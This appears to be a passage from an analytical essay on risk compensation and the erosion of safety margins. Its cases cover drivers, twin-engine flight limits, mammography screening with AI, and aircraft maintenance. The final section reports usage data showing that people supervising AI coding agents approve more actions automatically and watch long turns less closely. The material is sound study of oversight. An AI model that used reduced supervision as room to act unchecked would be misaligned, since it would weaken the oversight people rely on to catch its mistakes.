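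If people take more risk when a car becomes safer, they should take less when driving becomes more dangerous. Several of the clearest examples are of this second kind. Fuller had 12 army drivers follow another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days. As they became drowsy and exhausted, they left longer gaps behind the truck ahead.

Small cars give less protection than large ones. When two small cars collided, each driver's risk of death or serious injury was 2.35 times what it was when two large cars did. Yet Leonard Evans found 30% fewer injuries and deaths from collisions between small cars than from collisions between large ones, relative to the number of cars registered and after allowing for drivers' ages. Injuries and deaths were expected to be 135% higher but were 30% lower, so the offset share was 122%. Some of this is probably because people who like to drive fast tend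 to choose larger and more powerful cars.

The most famous case is the temporary fall in deaths after Sweden changed to driving on the right. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* records that the country, which had 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, switched sides on 3 September 1967. Planners had expected more accidents for a while. Deaths also fell in Iceland when it made the same change the following year. The temporary offset share was therefore above 100%, though nobody can calculate it exactly without knowing how many accidents the change would have caused if drivers had taken no extra care.

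The Swedish government had also spent years preparing the public for the switch to driving on the right, so drivers did not have to judge the danger for themselves. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gave drivers a better view for overtaking after the switch. The change may have been less dangerous than it felt. It shows how strongly a whole country can respond to an obvious hazard, but most road improvements are less sudden and easier to ignore.

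### The simulator that found overcompensation

Hoyes et al. tried to produce the same effect in a driving simulator. They recruited 70 people, half aged 18 to 30 and half aged 45 to 60. Everyone drove twice, for about ten minutes each time. The cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 mph in one session and 30 to 40 mph in the other. Oncoming traffic moved at the same speed in both, so overtaking the faster cars took longer and left less room for error.

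Drivers hit other vehicles significantly less often in the session that should have been more dangerous. They attempted about as many overtakes as before, but pulled out less often when they could see an oncoming car. They more than made up for the added danger, which again gives an offset share above 100%.

The drivers became safer in some ways, but they also drove faster and closer to the car in front. Hoyes et al. thought this was only because they got stuck behind faster cars. But faster traffic could also have made collisions less likely, since a driver closes in on a faster car more slowly and has more time to brake. Hoyes et al. based their claim that the session was more dangerous partly on two people in a pilot study who had said it felt that way.

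The researchers presented the result as support for risk homeostasis, but they conceded that the theory is compatible with a fall, a rise or no change in collisions in the short term. The experiment also made driving harder rather than safer, and people who take more care when overtaking becomes difficult won't necessarily take less care by the same amount when it becomes easy.

### Evans against Wilde

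The argument over national accident data was much fiercer. In *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, Evans (1986) rejected the theory. He accepted that drivers could cancel a safety gain completely, but found that they did not do so often. He added that the only field accident data offered in support of homeostasis refuted it.

In his reply, Wilde objected that one of Evans's cases ignored changes in the economy, another ignored how much people drove, and others were incomplete, irrelevant or unrepresentative. He accused Evans of reading the theory carelessly, but accepted that answering a refutation did not prove the theory right. He thought researchers could argue about old accident records forever and should run controlled field experiments instead. The Munich trial was such an experiment, and its accident count supported Wilde's view more than Evans's.

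By 1991 Evans had assembled 24 comparisons of expected and actual safety, on subjects ranging from driver education to crosswalks. Most did not show a 100% offset, which he considered enough to dismiss a theory that predicts one every time. When a journal gave much of an issue to the debate, he compared this to devoting an issue to whether the earth is flat.

Evans's best argument used differences too large for small adjustments to explain. US traffic deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. To keep deaths per hour the same, the average speed would have had to rise more than tenfold, say from 20 mph to over 200. Wilde also counts injuries and damage, but Evans thought no reasonable correction for them would bring the difference anywhere near zero.

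Wilde had drawn on American accident data. *Road-accident data* (Shannon, 1986) described problems with that analysis and tested the homeostasis theory against comparable British figures. Evans lists the paper among those that refute the theory.

The argument continued in the British Medical Journal, where Wilde, Robertson and Pless (2002), in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, set out both sides. Wilde argued that making one stretch of road safer may only move accidents to another. Robertson and Pless replied that people cannot hold their risk steady when they so rarely experience its consequences. The popularity of lotteries shows how poorly most people understand small probabilities. They also pointed out that drivers who wanted a constant level of risk could stop wearing seat belts once their cars had airbags, and that this does not happen. (Wilde could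 reply that the law still requires belts.)

Robertson and Pless gave most weight to a long-term trend. Deaths of American car occupants per mile fell by nearly two-thirds between 1964 and 1990, and the two attributed 90% of the fall to changes in the vehicles. Drivers would have had to go almost three times as fast to keep their risk of death per hour constant. The 90% figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without those changes, so it can be doubted in the same way as Peltzman's projection. The fall itself doesn't depend on such an estimate, and it is very hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of death per hour.

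### When the car does part of the driving

Better brakes tempt people to drive faster. Systems that take over part of the driving also tempt them to stop watching the road. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Carmakers designed it mainly for comfort, but smoother driving and reliable gaps could also prevent crashes.

Early experiments found that drivers gave up some of that margin. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, people using the system drove faster, came closer to the car ahead and braked harder in an emergency. Their usual driving style made little difference. Ward and colleagues found that drivers on a real motorway also went faster, left shorter gaps and paid less attention to lane position.

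The loss of attention mattered most when the system reached its limits. The early systems could not detect stationary objects. Nilsson had told drivers about this, but those using the system still braked too late for a stationary queue and hit it more often than those driving without the system. When Stanton and colleagues made a simulated system fail, four of twelve drivers hit the car in front. With so few drivers, the true share could be from about 10% to 65%. On a closed track, Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 people to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. The drivers braked within a safe time about a third less often with cruise control on, and those who enjoy strong sensations were slowest.

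These experiments, run from 1995 to 2004, lasted only hours, and most measured behaviour rather than crashes. We therefore can't use them to estimate an offset share for cars on the road today. Simple arithmetic shows why inattention can do so much harm. Suppose an attentive driver fails to deal with one hazard in 1,000, and a new system handles 95% of hazards and leaves the rest to the driver.

| | Hazards left to the driver | Driver misses | Total missed |
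|---|---|---|---|
| No system | All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| System, attentive driver | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| System, less attentive driver | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| System, inattentive driver | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |

The entire gain disappears once drivers miss one in 50 of the hazards the system leaves to them. At one in 20, the offset share is 258%, even though the system still works as promised. With a better system that handles 99% of hazards, drivers could miss one in ten of the rest before the gain disappeared. But they would also have a fifth as many chances to practise taking over, and much less reason to expect that they'd have to.

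Newer safety systems may affect drivers differently. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* compares national records of three safety systems in Israeli cars with a year of speeding tickets. Cars with the systems had more speeding tickets overall, but once the analysis accounted for parking tickets, the link appeared only among drivers who had some. Those drivers may be people who break rules anyway and may use a safer car to drive faster, while other drivers keep the safety benefit. The data can't show whether the systems caused the speeding, since people who like to speed might also choose better-equipped cars.

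The developer of a fully self-driving car can use up a safety gain just as a driver can. Suppose new software reacts half a second sooner, and the developer shortens the gap to the car ahead from 2 seconds to 1.6. That uses up 80% of the extra margin in every car in the fleet at once. A taxi driver in Munich might not have noticed following more closely, but the developer has to choose the new gap and write it into the software, where a regulator can ask to see it.

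### Which measures kept their benefit?

| Change | Evidence | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle standards | Peltzman | 100% |
| US vehicle standards | Crandall and Graham | Above 0%, well below 100% |
| US vehicle standards | Garbacz | About 0% |
| US seat-belt laws | Evans and Graham | About 16%, from deaths outside cars |
| US seat-belt use | Cohen and Einav | No clear harm outside cars, at most about 20% |
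| Studded tyres | Rumar and colleagues | Between 0% and 100% |
| Stronger acceleration | Evans and Herman | 74% |
| Anti-lock brakes | Munich taxi trial | About 100% by accidents, possibly less by harm |
| Smaller cars (more dangerous) | Leonard Evans | 122% |
| Less time to overtake (more dangerous) | Hoyes et al. | Above 100% |

Drivers seem to have kept most of the benefit of seat belts and probably of the early vehicle standards, but lost much more of the benefit of better brakes, tyres and acceleration. Visibility explains part of the difference, since Leonard Evans knew of no hidden improvement that had produced a measurable response from drivers. But it doesn't explain why drivers kept most of the benefit of seat belts, which they notice because they have to put them on. That result fits Rasmussen's view that drivers respond to how the car handles, because seat belts don't affect handling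 as better brakes do.

Airbags fit this explanation less well. Hoffer and Millner compared insurance claims for 21 car models before and after airbags became standard. Relative to other cars, injury claims became more frequent for 16 of the models and collision claims for 18. On Rasmussen's account, claim rates should have changed little. A later analysis of four pairs of years found more injury claims in two pairs and no effect in the other two. A bruise and a serious injury also each count as one claim, so claim rates are a poor guide to how many lives the airbags saved.

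Elvik and Vaa, whose review Vrolix cites, found that lighting a dark road reduced fatal accidents at night by 64% and injury accidents by 28%. This is a problem for the explanation that drivers offset the safety measures they notice, because they can see street lighting and easily respond by speeding up. Drivers also notice that motorways are easier to drive on, and go faster there, but the death rate per mile on ordinary rural main roads in America was about nine times the rate on urban motorways.

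Elvik's point about earlier adaptation may explain the result for lighting. Drivers cannot slow down for a pedestrian they have not seen, so they have little extra caution to give up when a street lamp makes the pedestrian visible. On a motorway, drivers can use some of the added safety to go faster, but they will not meet cars crossing in front of them at any speed.

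## What happened when aircraft, mines and hospitals became more reliable?

Drivers use up a safety gain gradually and rarely record this. Airlines and hospitals must record how far an aircraft may fly from an airport, or how many doctors must look at a scan, so researchers can trace their decisions. Some of these organisations deliberately cut back a protection after measuring how reliable their equipment had become, while others cut back without noticing how far they had gone.

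### How far may a twin-engine airliner fly from an airport?

If an airliner with two engines loses one, it has to reach an airport on the other. Regulators therefore limit how far away that airport may be, measured in minutes of flight on one engine. In *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the limit back to 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were usable landing fields every 100 miles along the route. A 60-minute limit followed in 1953 for aircraft with two or three engines, and since 1964 it has applied only to those with two.

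As jet engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for longer limits. The FAA allowed 75 minutes over the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific when conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) allowed 240 minutes in some regions and set no fixed limit in others. Airlines call these flights ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

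Each type of aircraft had to qualify for its extension, mainly on its in-flight shutdown rate, which is how often engines stop in the air per 1,000 hours of running. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design standards, sets the required rates.

We can estimate what these rates mean for safety. If each engine stops λ times an hour, the chance that one of the two stops during a flight of *T* hours is about 2*T*λ. The chance that the other then stops during a diversion of *D* hours is about *D*λ. The chance of losing both is therefore about

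2 × *T* × *D* × λ².

The last column of the table applies this to an eight-hour flight that is always as far from an airport as the rules allow. Real flights spend much of their time closer, so their risk is lower.

| Longest diversion | Required shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that both engines fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million flights |
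| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 156 million flights |

Defense Daily calculated that, at the lowest shutdown rate, a twin-engine aircraft making eight-hour flights has an engine shutdown about once in 6,200 flights. The aircraft would lose all engine power only if the other engine also failed within four hours.

From the top row to the bottom, engines become five times as reliable, which makes a double failure 25 times less likely if the diversion time stays the same. Doubling the diversion time offsets 4% of that reduction in probability (the offset share), so a double failure is still 12.5 times less likely than before.

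### What happened after the limits were raised

In 1985 airlines made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month. By 2004 they made more than 1,000 a day, and the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns had fallen to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA had once thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, but the fleet reached 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and the aggressive maintenance programmes that manufacturers introduced to keep the rate within the ETOPS limit. Airlines could continue these flights only if they and the manufacturers kept the rate low.

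No twin-engine aircraft has crashed on an extended flight because its two engines failed independently, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A thousand flights a day for ten years is about 3.65 million flights. If none of them ends in such a crash, the 3/*n* rule only puts the risk below about 1 in 1.2 million per flight. The engine shutdown rate is much better evidence because shutdowns happen often enough to count.

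Even engine shutdowns are too rare to judge a small airline by. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day run their engines for a total of 73,000 hours a year, so a single shutdown puts the airline's rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours, above the strictest limit, for the next 12 months. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone. It looks at the causes, and if it finds a systematic problem, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval.

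The calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently, but both can stop for the same reason. In 1983 a twin-engine aircraft landed in North America without power because it had taken on too little fuel. In August 2001 another lost its fuel through a leak over the Atlantic and glided to an airport. More reliable engines would not have helped in either case. The 2007 rule requires new designs to warn the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert. Other rules require three independent electrical generators, and fire suppression that lasts for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

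If the engine shutdown rate halves, a double failure becomes a quarter as likely on each flight, but with 30 times as many flights the expected total number of double failures rises more than sevenfold. Many of these flights replaced flights by three- and four-engine aircraft, however, so passengers as a whole did not face seven times the danger.

### The larger aircraft that nobody was checking

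While regulators concentrated on twin-engine aircraft, those with three or four engines lost some of their safety margin. New designs flew further, and airlines began to use polar routes. Meanwhile, the American military abandoned diversion airports at Adak in the Aleutians and on Wake Island. Three- and four-engine aircraft could cope with an engine failure, but they still needed somewhere to land after a fire, a medical emergency or a loss of cabin pressure.

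A jet that loses cabin pressure has to descend to about 10,000 feet, where it burns much more fuel. Boeing studied a modern four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves. If it lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, it could reach neither its destination nor the airport it had left. Regulations required it to carry enough oxygen for such an emergency, but not enough fuel. Aircraft with more than two engines accounted for 33 of the 73 cases of pressure loss in Boeing's sample for 1980 to 2000.

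Many operators objected to the new rules, arguing that 35 years of experience had shown they were unnecessary. The FAA accepted this argument for engine maintenance, since an aircraft with four engines can lose one and still have three. It rejected the argument for fuel and diversion planning, since a long record on routes with plenty of airports is weak evidence about routes with few.

This looks very much like the drift Rasmussen described. Aircraft designers, airlines and the military each made a sensible decision, but together those decisions left some flights with nowhere to land in an emergency. But here analysts found the problem before it caused a disaster.

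### Halving the vertical distance between aircraft

Altimeters calculate an aircraft's height from air pressure. Pressure changes more slowly with height in thin air, so a small error in measuring it becomes a larger error in feet. For decades controllers therefore kept aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. Better altimeters and autopilots allowed them to reduce this to 1,000 feet for aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The change, called the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), created six extra levels at which aircraft could fly. It began over the North Atlantic in 1997 and reached Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005.

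Suppose an altimeter's error has a standard deviation of 130 feet. The error in the vertical distance between two aircraft then has a standard deviation of about 184 feet, and a gap of 2,000 feet is nearly 11 standard deviations. If better altimeters halve the error, a gap of 1,000 feet is also nearly 11 standard deviations, so the aircraft are as well separated as before relative to altimeter error. In the terms used for roads, the offset share is 100%, because airlines and controllers have used the whole gain in accuracy to add capacity.

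More accurate altimeters don't prevent mistakes such as a pilot mishearing an instruction and climbing 1,000 feet too high. Under the old spacing, the aircraft would still be 1,000 feet from the next level, but under the new spacing it would be at a level another aircraft may be using. The recovery zone for this kind of mistake has therefore become smaller.

Mid-air collisions over southern Germany in 2002 and Brazil in 2006 killed 71 and 154 people, respectively. Both happened in airspace with the new spacing. In each case, the two aircraft had been flying at the same assigned height, so altimeter error did not cause the collision and more space between levels would not have prevented it. Two collisions are too few to show whether the accident rate rose or fell. The case therefore supports the view that the gain in altimeter accuracy was fully traded for closer spacing, but it allows no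 firm conclusion about total safety.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, so hospitals want to use artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the number of readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI.

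The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans got each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the scan first and turn on the marks at the end.

| | Double reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
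| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |

For every 1,000 women, the radiologists made about 920 fewer readings and found 1.4 more cancers, without calling back healthy women more often. This was a net improvement, even though the hospitals used much of the benefit to reduce work.

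*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The trial was designed to check that AI did not increase them by more than 20%. They were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20% but did not prove a reduction.

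Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help the patient. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the least aggressive kind of non-invasive cancer. Harmless tumours are therefore less likely to explain most of the difference.

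Nobody can calculate from MASAI the offset share, which is how much of the gain went to saving work. The additional cancers found and the readings saved have no common unit, and the trial had no group in which two radiologists read every scan with help from AI. Such a group would have shown how many more cancers the hospitals could have found by keeping all the readings.

Denmark's screening programme divided the gain differently, between less work, better detection and fewer false alarms. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that Denmark reduced its readings by a third after introducing AI. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Danish radiologists saved somewhat less work than Swedish ones. The Danish study compared different periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else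 may also have changed.

Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The MASAI trial tested one rule for deciding which scans get a second reading. Its results won't show whether a hospital can later safely let the AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist, or raise the score that triggers a second reading. The trial's radiologists were also experienced, with 11 of the 16 reading more than 5,000 scans a year. If the workload falls by 44% and a hospital keeps all its radiologists, one who used to read 5,000 scans a year will read about 2,800 and may gradually lose some skill.

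### Did the miners' safety lamp cost lives?

Coal miners once worked by the light of candles, which could ignite methane seeping from the coal. In 1815 Humphry Davy surrounded the flame of an oil lamp with fine wire gauze. The gauze cooled any burning gas inside the lamp, so the flame did not normally spread to the air outside.

In 1835, a House of Commons committee on mining accidents counted 447 deaths in Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the safety lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of 20%. The committee noted that the two counties were producing much more coal, and that owners were using the lamp to work gassy seams they had previously left alone.

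Measured by total deaths, the offset share was above 100% if the lamp should have saved any lives at all. But deaths per ton fell if output grew by more than 20%, which is quite likely in such a fast-growing coalfield. Officials also kept poor records of mining deaths before 1815, so part of the increase in recorded deaths may come from better counting.

The lamp itself had serious faults. A strong draught could push the flame through the gauze, and damaged gauze gave little protection. The light was so dim that some miners went back to candles. Deaths from these causes would have happened even if the owners had never opened a gassier seam, so they are not evidence of drift. The figures support the common story that the lamp failed to reduce total deaths, but they don't show how much of the failure came from more dangerous mining.

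### How Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals

Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. On the aircraft, an MD-80, a long screw turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The nut's thread had worn away, and the pilots lost control.

Mechanics had to grease the screw regularly to slow the wear, and measure its looseness in the nut to see how much thread was left. In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker traces how the time between greasings and the time between measurements both grew.

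| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s, as the manufacturer recommended | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Most of these steps followed from changes to the general maintenance schedule. Alaska greased the screw during a routine inspection, so when the airline spaced out its inspections, it also greased the screw less often. In 1996 it switched to greasing every eight months with no limit on flight hours, so aircraft that flew more spent more hours in the air between greasings.

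Alaska's major inspections came every 2,500 hours, but the recommended interval for checking the screw for wear was 3,600 hours, so the airline had reason to think that checking it at every inspection was wasteful. It decided to check the screw at every other inspection instead, which meant every 5,000 hours, 1,400 hours longer than recommended.

The two changes made each other worse. On the original schedule, mechanics would grease the screw about 12 times between wear checks, but by 1996 that had fallen to fewer than four. Missing one greasing left the screw without fresh grease for 600 or 700 hours in the 1960s, and for about 5,100 hours after 1996. Dekker reports that the recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled greasing, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any.

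Mechanics last checked the wear in 1997 and found it exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. They were unsure whether to replace the parts, which were not in stock. A repeat measurement showed less wear, and the aircraft went back into service. Nobody had to record these measurements, so nobody could see how quickly the thread was wearing.

Dekker argues that ordinary people doing ordinary work produced this disaster. The regulator agreed to the longer wear-check intervals, and each was only a small step from the one before. Greasing the screw was awkward. Mechanics often did it outdoors at night from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through two small panels, and one regularly wore a headlamp. They didn't report these conditions because they worked in them all the time.

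He goes too far when he writes that no rules were violated, at least if he means the whole story, because somebody seems to have missed the last greasing or done it badly. But the schedule called for greasing only every eight months, which left little margin for that mistake.

The case is strong evidence of marginal creep, but it shows little about what happens when equipment improves, because the screw had not become more reliable. Airlines had reported unexpectedly fast wear after a year of flying, so the manufacturer recommended the wear checks. Confidence grew over the following decades without any improvement in the screw, so there is no safety gain from which to calculate an offset share.

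### Can more safety measures make a very safe system worse?

None of the mechanics' difficulties counted as an incident, so even a good reporting system would probably have missed them. Dekker draws on the French safety researcher René Amalberti, who wrote in 2001 about "almost totally safe" systems such as commercial aviation and nuclear power. These have fewer than one disaster in 100,000 operations, or even in a million. Amalberti thought the methods that had made them safe would eventually stop working and could then do harm.

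In a dangerous system, accidents usually follow an obvious failure or mistake, which engineers can fix and expect fewer accidents. Once they have fixed the obvious problems, the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small events, none of which could cause an accident by itself. Engineers cannot tell which combination will cause an accident by collecting more reports of small events.

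People still demand improvement after every accident, so the organisation adds another rule, alarm or check. Each addition gives staff more to do and can interact with everything already in place. Operators also make fewer small mistakes, so they get less practice at noticing and correcting them. Amalberti argued that an extra measure may eventually create more hazardous combinations than it removes.

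Finding out whether a measure works is also almost impossible. As with the Munich taxis, detecting a 10% reduction requires about 3,000 accidents in all, and at their 2025 rate of 51 a year, airlines would need nearly 60 years to record that many. Managers can't wait that long, and few would remove a rule without evidence, so the number of rules keeps growing.

Amalberti's argument is plausible, but ETOPS counts against its broader versions. The FAA added many requirements to an industry that was already very safe, and engines became twice as reliable as the agency had thought possible. Amalberti could answer that engine shutdowns are not disasters. They are common enough for engineers to study one by one, so the old methods still work on them. His warning applies better to rules that aim directly at the rarest accidents, where nobody can measure the result. He did not show how often such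 rules do more harm than good.

### The organisations that drifted and did not crash

Investigators examined Alaska Airlines' maintenance schedules because one of its aircraft had crashed. They would not have written a similar report on an airline that lengthened its maintenance intervals without having an accident. The main criticism of drift accounts is that they rely on accident investigations and leave out such cases.

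Suppose that 900 airlines out of 1,000 lengthen their maintenance intervals over twenty years, and that longer intervals make no difference to safety.

| | Crash | No crash | Share that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthened intervals | 9 | 891 | 1% |
| Kept intervals the same | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Nine of the ten accident reports will accurately describe an airline that gradually lengthened its intervals and then had a crash. Readers will naturally but mistakenly conclude that longer intervals are dangerous, because no investigator has visited the 891 airlines in the middle column, which lengthened their intervals and did not crash.

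Dekker criticises accident investigators for using hindsight to list flaws that nobody recognised as flaws at the time, but he also relies on hindsight when he describes the same history as "drift towards disaster". The ETOPS limits on how far twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport rose from 60 minutes to 75, 120, 180, 207 and 240, under steady pressure from the airlines. If a twin-engine airliner had crashed in the middle of the Atlantic in 1995, an investigator could have presented the earlier increases as a clear case of drift.

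Dekker also writes that "all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes." If that is true, finding drift before an accident tells us very little, because we would have found it whether or not an accident followed.

Defenders of drift accounts have some good replies. The change in maintenance intervals is documented in dated records that the airline made before the crash, so hindsight could only affect how dangerous the change looks. The physical mechanism was also clear. A screw with less grease wears faster, and mechanics who check it less often find the wear later. An engineer could have pointed this out in 1990 without knowing about any crash. And in very safe industries, anyone who insists on comparing accident rates may have to wait decades for enough accidents.

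Researchers can also look for drift before anything goes wrong. The FAA's case for making four-engine aircraft carry more fuel rested partly on a calculation rather than a crash. Williams (2011), in *Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety*, studied two English hospitals during consecutive winter months, when demand for inpatient care was high. He chose them for their workload rather than because of a disaster. His third case, however, was the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, known for serious failures of patient care.

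Williams added a fourth boundary to Rasmussen's three, and hospitals cross it when they miss government targets. He identified five patterns of behaviour in the hospitals. These included safe practice and slow drift, but a hospital could also tip or collapse towards failure as it became overcrowded. Staff came to regard lower standards of care as normal, as Rasmussen's model predicts. The three cases show that researchers can observe drift without starting from an accident, but not how often it happens or how many patients it harms.

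These replies justify using drift to explain how a particular margin disappeared, but they don't support the stronger claim that organisations under pressure usually drift into accidents. Testing that claim would require following a large group of organisations from the start, including those that never have an accident. For Alaska, it would help even to compare how far other airlines that flew the MD-80 lengthened their intervals and how worn their screws were.

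The planned cases suggest that an organisation can give up a visible protection without having more accidents. Twin-engine aircraft now fly much further from airports, and most of the mammograms that the Swedish trial assigned to AI had one reader instead of two. In both cases, better equipment moved the boundary of acceptable performance outward faster than the operating point followed it, so the real margin probably grew. Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals without a comparable improvement in equipment. The schedule alone doesn't show which kind of change has happened, so organisations need to measure engine shutdowns, missed cancers or thread wear.

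## Are AI agents given harder work and less supervision as they improve?

AI agents run commands, edit files and send messages by themselves. The companies that supply them can measure supervision much more closely than an airline could, because every approval and interruption passes through their software. Their records mostly cover programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. The records also come from companies that earn more when people use agents more.

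### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

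Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

These findings fit together if experienced users trust the agent more and also supervise it differently. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to notice that it is going wrong and stop it. Letting it run depends on the recovery zone, because the mistake has already begun when the user steps in. This works well for an edited file, which the user can restore, but not for an email that has reached a customer. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible on the service that other companies use to build their own agents.

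However, interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, while in 17% they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

The study also compares newer and more experienced users, rather than agents of differing reliability. People who had a bad experience may have quit long before their 750th session, so that the users who remained were the more trusting ones. The study therefore supports the idea that trust grows with use, but it can't show how much of the change came from better models.

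Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout.

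Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies' software teams, found a clearer response to a new model. The longest turns lasted 70 to 100 minutes with the previous model, rose above 150 minutes soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90, so most of the increase was temporary.

At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people step in mainly when something goes wrong, interventions should fall as the agent improves, even if they watch as closely as before. To find out whether staff were also watching less, Anthropic would need to count the mistakes that nobody noticed.

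### The tasks are getting harder

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It estimated what each piece of work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software includes deploying and configuring it, so a mistake can reach a live system immediately.

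Success rates rose over the same months, but they would have stayed flat if people had used the whole improvement to attempt harder work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers also gave agents increasingly complex tasks, and the agents succeeded more often. In both cases, harder work seems to have offset only part of the improvement, measured by failures per task. The evidence from Claude Code is rough, because a model estimated both the value of the work and whether it succeeded.

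Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found a larger change among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent. They estimated how long an experienced person would need for each task. The share of individual users who delegated at least one task of more than eight hours in a month rose from 2.1% to 25.6%, mostly in the first half of 2026. One such task was enough to count, so these users did not necessarily delegate long tasks regularly. The number of weekly users also grew more than fivefold in those months, and the new users may have wanted different things from the existing ones.

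Harder work also tends to get less supervision. On Anthropic's service for other companies, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not have stopped at the right moments.

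### How much can one person watch?

Jellyfish classed supervision as low when a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn. By this measure, 9% of ordinary turns had low supervision, compared with 83% of the very longest. Part of the difference comes from how turns are defined, since a turn ends when the user types something. A person who checks in with an agent every ten minutes produces several short turns instead of a long one. Some long turns also involved little work, such as one in which the agent spent over three hours waiting for automated tests to finish.

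People who run several agents at once face a more basic limit on how closely they can supervise each one. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two at once.

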